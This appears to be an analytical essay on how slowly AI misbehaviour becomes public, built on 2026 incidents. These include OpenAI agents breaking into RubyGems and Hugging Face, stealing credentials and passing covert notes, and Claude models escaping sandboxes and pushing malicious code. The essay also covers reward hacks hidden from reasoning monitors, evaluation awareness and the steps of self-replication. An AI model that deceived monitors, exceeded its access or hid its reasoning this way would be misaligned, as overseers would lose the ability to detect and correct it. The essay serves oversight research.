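RubyGems noticed the attack almost immediately but didn't recognise it as AI misbehaviour. On 12 May, a member of its security team announced a major malicious attack, and RubyGems paused new registrations. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) quotes a board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind RubyGems, who called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". For four months, anyone could read about the attack, but nobody outside OpenAI could have counted it as a misalignment event.

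Three outside researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, eventually linked the RubyGems packages to OpenAI agents. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarises their evidence. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or contact details, and the code looked machine-written. The agents had also used the same tricks to fetch the same sorts of files as the OpenAI agents that had taken over a German-language wiki. One agent had described its own actions as malicious in a code comment. This kind of attribution depends on agents being careless, and more careful agents might have passed as ordinary spammers indefinitely.

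OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but said they were carrying out "benign tasks" and retrieving public information. Geo News' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, say researchers* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, the agents had also tried to steal users' credentials and had run their own code on the servers of a related documentation site. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempted theft succeeded. Both descriptions could be true, since an agent can break into a system to complete a harmless task. But a company that classifies such a case as "benign tasks" may never count it as misalignment.

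When an AI attacks another company, the victim and the AI's developer each hold part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its servers and said on 16 July that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it didn't know whether a criminal was directing that system. It had already called in the FBI (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). OpenAI had the agents' logs. On 20 July the two companies found that they held the same stolen credentials, which showed that the attacking agents were OpenAI's. When agents misbehave entirely inside their developer's systems, no outside victim has evidence of it.

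### Reporting it inside the company

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking exercises and worked out that agents were using a software repository to leave messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the exercises did not need to stop.

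The third sign came on 5 July, when responders found that the agents had taken over the repository. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know at that time about the message board or why it mattered. Some of the company's staff had identified the board eight days earlier.

People had noticed the behaviour with existing technology, and at least one group had largely understood it, but the information did not reach anyone who both grasped its importance and could halt the work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI has since promised a protocol that sets out which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

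*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying that the attack felt like a big warning shot externally, but that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". This hints that other incidents were kept internal, but one anonymous remark can't support an estimate of how many. The remark fits the record of May and June, none of which was public when the employee spoke.

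### Publishing

The public first heard about the May events on 5 August, when two OpenAI employees spoke at the Black Hat security conference. They traced the origins of the attack to 7 May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The attack itself had been public for two weeks by the time of the talk. The public therefore learned that agents had broken into another company before it learned that they had earlier exchanged forbidden notes, so the notes could not serve as a warning of the more serious break-in.

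Some incidents stay secret because a company chooses not to disclose them. OpenAI said nothing about the takeover of the German-language wiki while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, and outside researchers revealed the takeover in early September. It is unclear whether OpenAI also chose to keep the RubyGems attack secret. Willison points out that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own logs or found it and chosen not to tell the victim.

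OpenAI's full report, published on 26 August, gives some support to the first possibility. It describes a file that an agent wrote to Hugging Face on 26 May as the earliest confirmed file written to an outside platform, but OpenAI's agents had uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems 15 days earlier. OpenAI might have left RubyGems out as a separate matter, but the simpler explanation is that it didn't know about the uploads. If so, OpenAI missed the attack despite having three months of internal records and a company-wide investigation, even though RubyGems had announced it on social media the day after it began.

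Companies also have reasons to disclose. Hugging Face had already announced an attack and reported it to the authorities when OpenAI linked its own agents to it, so OpenAI would have struggled to stay silent. It issued its statement the next day, 21 July. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who thinks the disclosure also suited a company preparing to sell shares, because investors take stories of dangerous models as evidence of powerful ones. That motive would favour disclosing dramatic incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company, over ones that suggest bad management, such as an ignored alert.

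One disclosure also tends to prompt others. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both announced in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. News reports of incidents can therefore increase because companies are looking for and disclosing more of them, even if AIs aren't misbehaving more often.

### Five delays from 2026

Each delay in the table runs from the agents' first unauthorised action against the outside party to the first public statement linking that action to the organisation running the agents. METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months, so a delay of d months spans d/3.6 doublings. A two-month delay spans about 0.56 of a doubling, during which the tasks that models can handle become nearly 50% longer.

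| Case | Event | Detection | First disclosure | Full account | Delay | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 7 to 13 July; break-in from 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI 19 to 20 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July | 26 August | 10 days | 0.09 |
| AISI's cyber testing | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 4 August | 10 days | 0.09 |
| False police tip from Claude | 18 July | Within about two months | 9 October | 9 October | 83 days | 0.76 |
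| German-language wiki | May | Before September | Early September, by outside researchers | Same | 3 to 4 months | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| RubyGems | 11 May | RubyGems by 12 May; OpenAI's date unclear | 11 September, by outside researchers | Same | 123 days | 1.12 |

The first disclosure often contained little. OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face attack in a short preliminary statement, and three days later the company would not say when a full account would follow (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The full account came 46 days after the break-in, or 0.42 of a doubling. It ran to 37 pages, alongside 91 from the outside investigators (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). For most of those 46 days, the public had no account of how the agents had cooperated.

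In one of the two cases with short delays, the victim had already gone public, and in the other, a government body with no product to sell was running the agents. The three longer delays involved a company that had missed the event or had not announced it. Five cases are far too few to establish a rule, and they don't include the longest known delay. Anthropic disclosed on 9 September that Claude had broken into an outside system in January, more than seven months and at least two doublings earlier.

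### From single cases to the first of a kind

The gap depends on when the public first learns of a kind of event, which is different from the delay in any one case. The Hugging Face attack became public within 10 days and was the first widely known break-in by a developer's own agents, but Claude's January case happened earlier. For this kind of event, T_pub − T_occ is therefore about six months, or between 1.6 and 1.8 doublings. If the January case doesn't count, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation, the earliest known case is RubyGems and the lag is 71 days. Finding an older case would lengthen either lag, and only finding an earlier disclosure could shorten it.

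How long the first public case takes to appear depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose events of some kind happen λ times a month and each has a probability p of becoming public. On average, it takes 1/p events to produce a public one, so the expected wait after the first event is:

(1/p − 1)/λ months, plus the delay in the case that becomes public

In an invented example where one event in ten becomes public, the wait for the first public case is about two weeks if there are 20 events a month. If there is one event every two months, the wait is 18 months, which is five doublings at the current pace. In general, secrecy hardly delays public knowledge of common misbehaviour such as editing tests, because companies would have to hide nearly every case. It can delay knowledge of rare and serious misbehaviour much longer. Serious events are more likely to have victims who complain, which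 makes them more likely to become public, but an attempt to set up a rogue deployment inside a company would be rare and have no outside victim.

Known delays also understate the true average delay, because a case that is still secret has no delay to measure. An event from October 2026 can appear in a list made in early December only if it became public within about two months. If two events happened each month for a year, one becoming public after one month and the other after seven, the true average delay would be four months. At the end of the year, an observer would know of 11 of the quick ones and 5 of the slow ones, and would calculate an average of 2.9 months. If events are becoming more frequent, recent and quickly reported ones make up more of the list, and the error is larger. Epidemiologists correct for the same problem when they count recent infections, but they usually know from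 earlier outbreaks how long reports take to arrive, and there is no such history for AI.

### Who can see which models

Users can report only what released models do, so the 698 incidents that people posted on X don't cover unreleased models. Only a small number of OpenAI staff could use the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so no customer could have reported its misbehaviour.

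For models that are released, the lag between first internal use and release adds to the disclosure lag. This lag varies by model, and to measure it an outsider would need to know when internal use began, which companies have little reason to announce. Government review may lengthen it. According to ABC News, a June 2026 executive order set up a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. If the company uses the model internally during that month, the public falls up to 0.28 of a doubling further behind.

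Suppose the lag were longer, and a company used each new model internally for three months before releasing it. At the current pace, the length of task that models can handle would grow by 0.83 of a doubling in that time. When customers had a model that could handle 10-hour tasks, the company's own staff would have one that could handle tasks of nearly 18 hours. If the new model started doing something alarming on its first day of internal use, and users reported it on the day of release, the public would still hear about it three months after it began.

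A few outsiders see more. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an assessment in early 2026, as well as non-public information about how the companies used them. This access is much better than relying on users, but it was for a single assessment of a fixed period, and the May attacks came after it.

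### What the law requires

OpenAI had no legal duty under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act to tell anyone about the Hugging Face attack, according to Booth. Both laws require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law, told Booth that with such a high bar "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed.

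As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's limit is 72 hours. One of California's categories of reportable incidents covers an AI that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must publish a yearly summary without company names. The first is due in 2027, so the state has not yet produced any statistics under the law.

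The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident mostly by its results, such as a death or lasting disruption to critical infrastructure. As in California, the reports go to an official body, not to the public.

These thresholds are poorly suited to estimating the gap, because a law that applies only near catastrophe will miss most warning shots, though they make sense for emergency services, which need to hear about disasters. Even if a report were filed on time, the gap would be measured only from when officials or the company made it public. Bores's preferred version would have helped more, because it would have covered break-ins with limited damage, but it would still have depended on companies noticing and recognising them.

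### Outsiders inside the companies

Shortly after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed going further than a reporting duty. Companies would systematically log every such incident and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, or up to about one doubling, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

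METR and Redwood had only part of this access in their investigation at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. The public account of what happened in May therefore came from OpenAI alone, and it did not include the RubyGems attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in October and November 2026 to embed outside evaluators more permanently, with limits on what they may publish. Evaluators who are already inside a company when something happens can shorten the first three steps. For example, they might have heard about the message board in May or June and told somebody senior. At the last step, the company can still remove or delay information, which matters most for events it would rather not discuss.

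Measuring the gap could avoid much of that conflict, because evaluators would only need to publish what kind of event occurred, when it occurred and when the company found it, not transcripts or technical methods. Those facts reveal few trade secrets, and a company could agree to release them within a fixed number of days even if the full account took months.

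## If visible incidents become rarer, is AI safer or better at hiding?

Suppose AIs misbehave λ times a month and each case has a probability p of becoming visible, so people see λp cases a month on average. If λ is 20 and p is one half, they see 10. A later drop to 5 could mean that the AIs misbehave half as often, which leaves 5 hidden cases a month, or that they misbehave as often as before but p has fallen to one quarter, which leaves 15.

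An AI has become safer, in the sense used here, if it is less inclined to misbehave even when nobody is checking. It has become better at hiding if it behaves well mainly when it suspects a test, or if it misbehaves as much as before but leaves fewer traces. Training can produce either kind of hiding by accident, without the AI planning it.

Safer AI would lower λ and better hiding would lower p, but either change would make T_pub later without moving T_dang. This would shorten the gap for kinds of event the public has not seen yet, such as a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control. A fall in p would mean the public had lost warnings it needed, whereas a fall in λ would mean there were fewer incidents to warn about. Carlsmith expected warnings to become rarer as AIs grew more strategic, whether or not alignment improved, and in 2026 some measured rates fell sharply.

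### The fall after Mythos 5

Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts the scenarios in which they use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Because the sandbox was weakened, these figures are useful only for comparing models, not for estimating how often they overreach in ordinary work.

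AISI found a similar fall in a test it built after its July incident, when Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. Every run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, because agents on long jobs often work from such summaries and one had played a part in the real incident. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why some stopped short of doing so.

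| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
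| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The rate fell only among Anthropic's models. Across three OpenAI models of increasing capability, it rose from 0% to 7% to 32%. Starting from Mythos 5 also makes Anthropic's improvement look larger, because it was the worst model AISI tested. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1, the rate fell from 8% to 0.3%, which is still a large drop.

The two zeros also mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be too difficult. A rate that is low because the model lacks the skill will probably rise as models improve, which may partly explain why the rate rose in GPT-5.5's successors.

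### How much could recognising the test explain?

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models mentioned this far more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models behaved better because of their training or because they had recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's analysis, published the same day, which suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The two views are compatible, but supporting Anthropic's suggestion would require evidence from models that did not suspect a test.

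Mythos 5.2 is even more likely to suspect that it is being tested. AISI reported in December that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. But a model can consider that possibility without believing it, and could then behave exactly as before.

Anthropic's own figure is much lower because it measures something narrower. An investigator reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests using interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link this suspicion to a definite choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with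 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on which figure applies to the sandbox tests. Assume, as the worst case, that Mythos 5.2 is no safer than Mythos 5. It uses outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. To bring the overall rate down to 3.1%, suspicion would have to affect its behaviour in this fraction of scenarios:

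1 − 3.1/39 ≈ 92%

If the relevant figure is 96%, suspicion could account for the whole fall. If it is 43%, suspicion would bring the rate down only to about 22%, so more than half the fall would need another explanation, such as better training. Neither figure comes from the sandbox tests, so they can't settle which explanation is right. But Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by reporting how often the model used outside credentials in scenarios where its internal readings showed no suspicion.

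That is close to cheema's complaint. Anthropic has measured how often its model suspects a test, but has published little or nothing about how much that suspicion changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The company's constitution for Claude asks it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude did so, a high rate of suspicion would be harmless. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely to be present across all situations, but lists as one limit of its case that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

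Tests can also exaggerate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks the whole environment is fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still want evaluators to take such results seriously. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was targeting real people but described them as simulated.

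### Misbehaviour without the words

An AI can also misbehave as often as before and stop mentioning it. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes how this happened by mistake in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning, so it discouraged the model from writing about hacks as well as from doing them.

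According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61% over the run, but features of the finished solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model made without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If hacks increased in line with the suspicious features, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Hacks disclosed in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while undisclosed hacks rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted disclosed hacks would have shown a 10% improvement, and one that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

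Google also had a rough control, a comparable run in which it had removed the training process's access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably suppressed them in the other. This is a single small run, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to deceive anyone. It had learned to leave out words that lowered its score. But a count of incidents based on written reasoning would have fallen just as it would have if the model had been hiding its hacking deliberately.

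Training can also affect whose preferences a model follows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and its users or developers favoured another. These preferences normally coincide, so good behaviour can't show which of them a model is following. When the two conflicted, later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

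If a model with that habit predicts that the grader will reward restraint, it will show restraint wherever it expects to be graded. It would then do well in tests but could behave quite differently elsewhere. The run had no safety training, so the study shows which way reinforcement learning can push a model, but not how far it has pushed the models people use.

An AI's written reasoning used to be one of the better ways to check whether it was hiding something, but it is becoming less reliable even without an accident like Google's. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AIs possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters because monitoring usually relies on a second AI to review the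 first one's actions and the reasoning it wrote while planning them.

Incidents may become harder to see partly because models can now do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best earlier model AISI had tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. This doesn't show that models can plot without writing anything down, and long projects probably still require written steps, but models can now do longer stretches of work that a monitor cannot see.

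### Evidence that training has helped

The improvement may still be real. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (May 2026), gives the best evidence that training can change behaviour well outside the situations it covers. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

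Giving advice is very different from acting under temptation, so the model could not have learned to pass the test by practising it. It might still have recognised that it was being tested. The researchers also trained the model directly on cases like those in the test, which improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. A company that drills its models on a known test can therefore produce a falling rate without the models hiding anything or becoming much safer.

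Good judgement may also not reliably lead to good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary Mythos 5 was working from. These indicated that the maintainer of the project it was attacking was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the researchers added more of them, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample they observed. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

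Of the other six models in this experiment, all but Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked after giving the right answer. Giving bad answers to ethics questions less often is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves more safely. Opus 5.5 did better in both its answers and its behaviour, but the researchers think its awareness of being tested may partly explain that.

Results from actual use are somewhat more reassuring. In its published assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses and found no long-term strategic deception. But Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to state falsehoods more often than other recent Claude models, and an outside tester saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached.

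In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the safety document for Anthropic's latest model, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. However, Mowshowitz objects to the company's decision that the model does not cross a separate threshold for automated AI research.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how little a falling count can prove. The numbers here are illustrative. Start at even odds between "safer" and "hiding". Suppose a fall in visible incidents has a probability of 0.8 if AIs are safer and 0.6 if they are hiding better. Then:

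new odds = old odds × (0.8/0.6) = 1 × 1.33, or a 57% chance of "safer"

The fall in visible incidents barely changes the odds because both explanations predict it. Now suppose researchers also find a low rate of misbehaviour in tests that the model does not recognise as tests. Suppose too that this result has a probability of 0.8 if AIs are safer but only 0.1 if they are hiding, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be expected to misbehave here. The result is then eight times as likely if AIs are safer, so the odds of "safer" rise from 1.33 to 10.7, or a 91% chance.

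Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if each result adds new evidence. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others, so falls in five recognisable tests could leave the chance of "safer" barely above 57%, the figure for a single test. If the five results were independent, the odds would be 1.33⁵, or an 81% chance.

The next table starts from a 57% chance that AI is safer and uses invented probabilities for four kinds of evidence. The two middle columns give the chance of a reassuring result if AI is safer and if it is better at hiding. The last two columns give the chance that AI is safer after a reassuring or a worrying result.

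| Evidence | Reassuring, if safer | Reassuring, if hiding | "Safer" after a reassuring result | "Safer" after a worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the model does not recognise | 0.8 | 0.1 | 91% | 23% |
| Audits of real use | 0.8 | 0.3 | 78% | 28% |
| Interpretability checks | 0.7 | 0.4 | 70% | 40% |
| Motives behind remaining misbehaviour | 0.95 | 0.8 | 61% | 25% |

Unrecognised tests come first, but only if the model really fails to recognise them, and its silence is poor evidence of that. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of AISI's runs, yet when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. The question may have suggested the idea, or the model may already have had it without writing it down. Suppose there is an even chance that a hiding model recognised the test, and that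 it would behave well 90% of the time if it did. The probability of a reassuring result under "hiding" then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the 91% falls to 68%.

Audits of real use avoid the staging problem, because people's actual work doesn't look like an alignment test. They rank lower because an audit finds only what leaves a trace. Anthropic ran into this limit when it looked for cases where Claude had reached outside systems during hacking exercises. It first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that contained another break-in. According to Anthropic, a wider search then used an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The filter selected for signs of internet access, so it would have missed misbehaviour that stayed inside the company's own systems. The transcripts also came largely from tests and training, so judging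 ordinary behaviour would require a similar search of customers' use.

A model's bad reasoning can also mislead its monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used motivated reasoning to conclude that its target was simulated. In every clearly invalid argument they found, the conclusion favoured continuing. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such files. They add that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model in a similar incident at the company, because the reasoning made the attack look acceptable. Low incident rates from monitoring, including the 0.01%, are therefore weaker evidence of safety.

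Interpretability checks could in principle detect a model's unwritten suspicion that it is being tested, and Anthropic's 43% figure shows that they already detect something. They rank third because the tools are still imperfect, and when they find nothing, the investigator may just have looked for the wrong thing. They may be most useful for identifying tests the model didn't recognise, so that researchers can calculate the misbehaviour rate in those tests alone.

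The motives behind the remaining misbehaviour offer almost no reassurance. Anthropic reports that the misbehaviour it caught from Mythos 5.1 was aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. AISI thinks the same was probably true of Mythos 5's attacks, though it finds motives hard to analyse. But if an AI were hiding its misbehaviour, what people caught would mostly look like this too, because cheating on a task is easier to notice than a patient attempt to gain power.

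A change in agents' motives would be much more informative than a change in the number of incidents. If agents began to take passwords, computing power or access that their task did not require, and kept them after it ended, a fall in incidents would not be very reassuring. The nearest example so far is the Hugging Face agents' open-ended effort to get better internet access.

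## What counts as dangerous capability, and how close is it?

Researchers use at least five thresholds for the dangerous capability that ends the gap. Some AIs may already have reached the lowest threshold, and nobody knows how to test for the highest.

| Threshold | What the AI would have to be able to do | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Start a rogue deployment | Launch agents on a company's computers that no human knows about or has approved | METR's assessment of four companies' agents in early 2026 |
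| Keep one going | Stay running while skilled people make a determined effort to stop it | The same assessment |
| Survive and spread outside the developer | Take its own weights, get money and computers, install itself and keep working | Tests of the separate steps |
| Automate AI research | Choose, run and interpret experiments as well as a company's staff can | Time horizons, and a study of the pace of research at Anthropic |
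| Overpower human institutions | Defeat or take control of governments and armed forces | Nothing direct |

AIs don't have to cross these thresholds in this order. A model could automate its developer's research, at the developer's request, without being able to keep itself running anywhere else. Automated research harms nobody by itself, but it is on the list because it could help AIs reach the other thresholds sooner.

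### Rogue deployments

In early 2026, METR judged that agents at the four companies it assessed plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But that spring it considered making one robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down well beyond the agents' observed capabilities.

The observed capabilities may understate what agents can do. METR inferred them partly from incidents in which agents were cheating on a task, and such incidents don't show whether an agent could outlast a shutdown effort if it never tried to. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

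The companies had some influence over the result. Any of them could have left the exercise without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

### Surviving outside the developer

An AI would need several different skills to operate independently. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in April 2025, divides them into four areas: getting money and other resources, copying the model's weights out, installing them on new computers, and staying in operation there. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups.

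The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions, that fell to 9 groups. Models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights despite simple security measures. They struggled to pass some services' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

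Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. That may be good enough for renting a server, where a failure does little harm, but not for a step where one failure would alert the developer.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its standard for self-replication is demanding, since the model must install a complete, working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. The February update added a scenario with limited resources and a constant threat of termination. The report covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

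In its hacking tests, models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning. They were poor at correcting their own errors, so they often succeeded on the first try or not at all. These results point to a weakness that would matter for survival, because an AI running its own servers would have to cope with failed payments and broken software for months. However, the report includes no model released after January 2026, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July kept long projects going for days.

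Seven of the 13 models have weights that anyone can download, so for these only the steps after copying the weights out are difficult. Size is still a problem. The largest of the seven, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a copy takes up a terabyte and needs expensive specialised servers, so a few hijacked laptops would not be enough.

### How METR measures time horizons

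Testing whether AI can automate research is easier, because much of the work consists of programming tasks that a company or an outsider can set and score. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays professionals who average about five years of relevant experience to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same task six times. Using results from over a hundred tasks, it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs.

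A simple curve of this type is:

p = 1/(1 + t/H)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, p is 50%. It rises to 80% when t is a quarter of H, and to 99% when t is one ninety-ninth of H. An agent with a time horizon of 27 hours would then be 80% reliable on tasks of just under 7 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes. The curve that fits a real model may be steeper or shallower, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks. But a plan that fails if any step goes wrong requires much higher reliability than 50%, so a long time horizon may exaggerate how close an AI is to carrying one out.

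The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The human comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so an employee who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task much sooner.

By 2026 METR's tests were becoming inadequate for measuring the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) announced an enlarged set of tasks in January, it reported human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or longer and used estimates for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

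Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. In a June summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success may overstate the model's capability, while counting it as a failure may miss an ability to solve the task honestly. In the version of the gap that starts with reward hacking, the same behavior therefore makes the end point, dangerous capability, harder to measure.

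### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published results on tasks that take humans far longer than its earlier ones, some of which have no single right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, such as making a program run as well as possible, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested.

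In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. It grew to 27 hours over 20 months, doubling every 4.2 months on average, which is a little slower than METR's current figure. The difference could mean that progress has sped up, but the evidence is weak because the tasks also changed. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

Models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues saw progress on tasks that are hard to score, but these weaker results suggest that a 27-hour time horizon in programming doesn't carry over to every kind of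 research.

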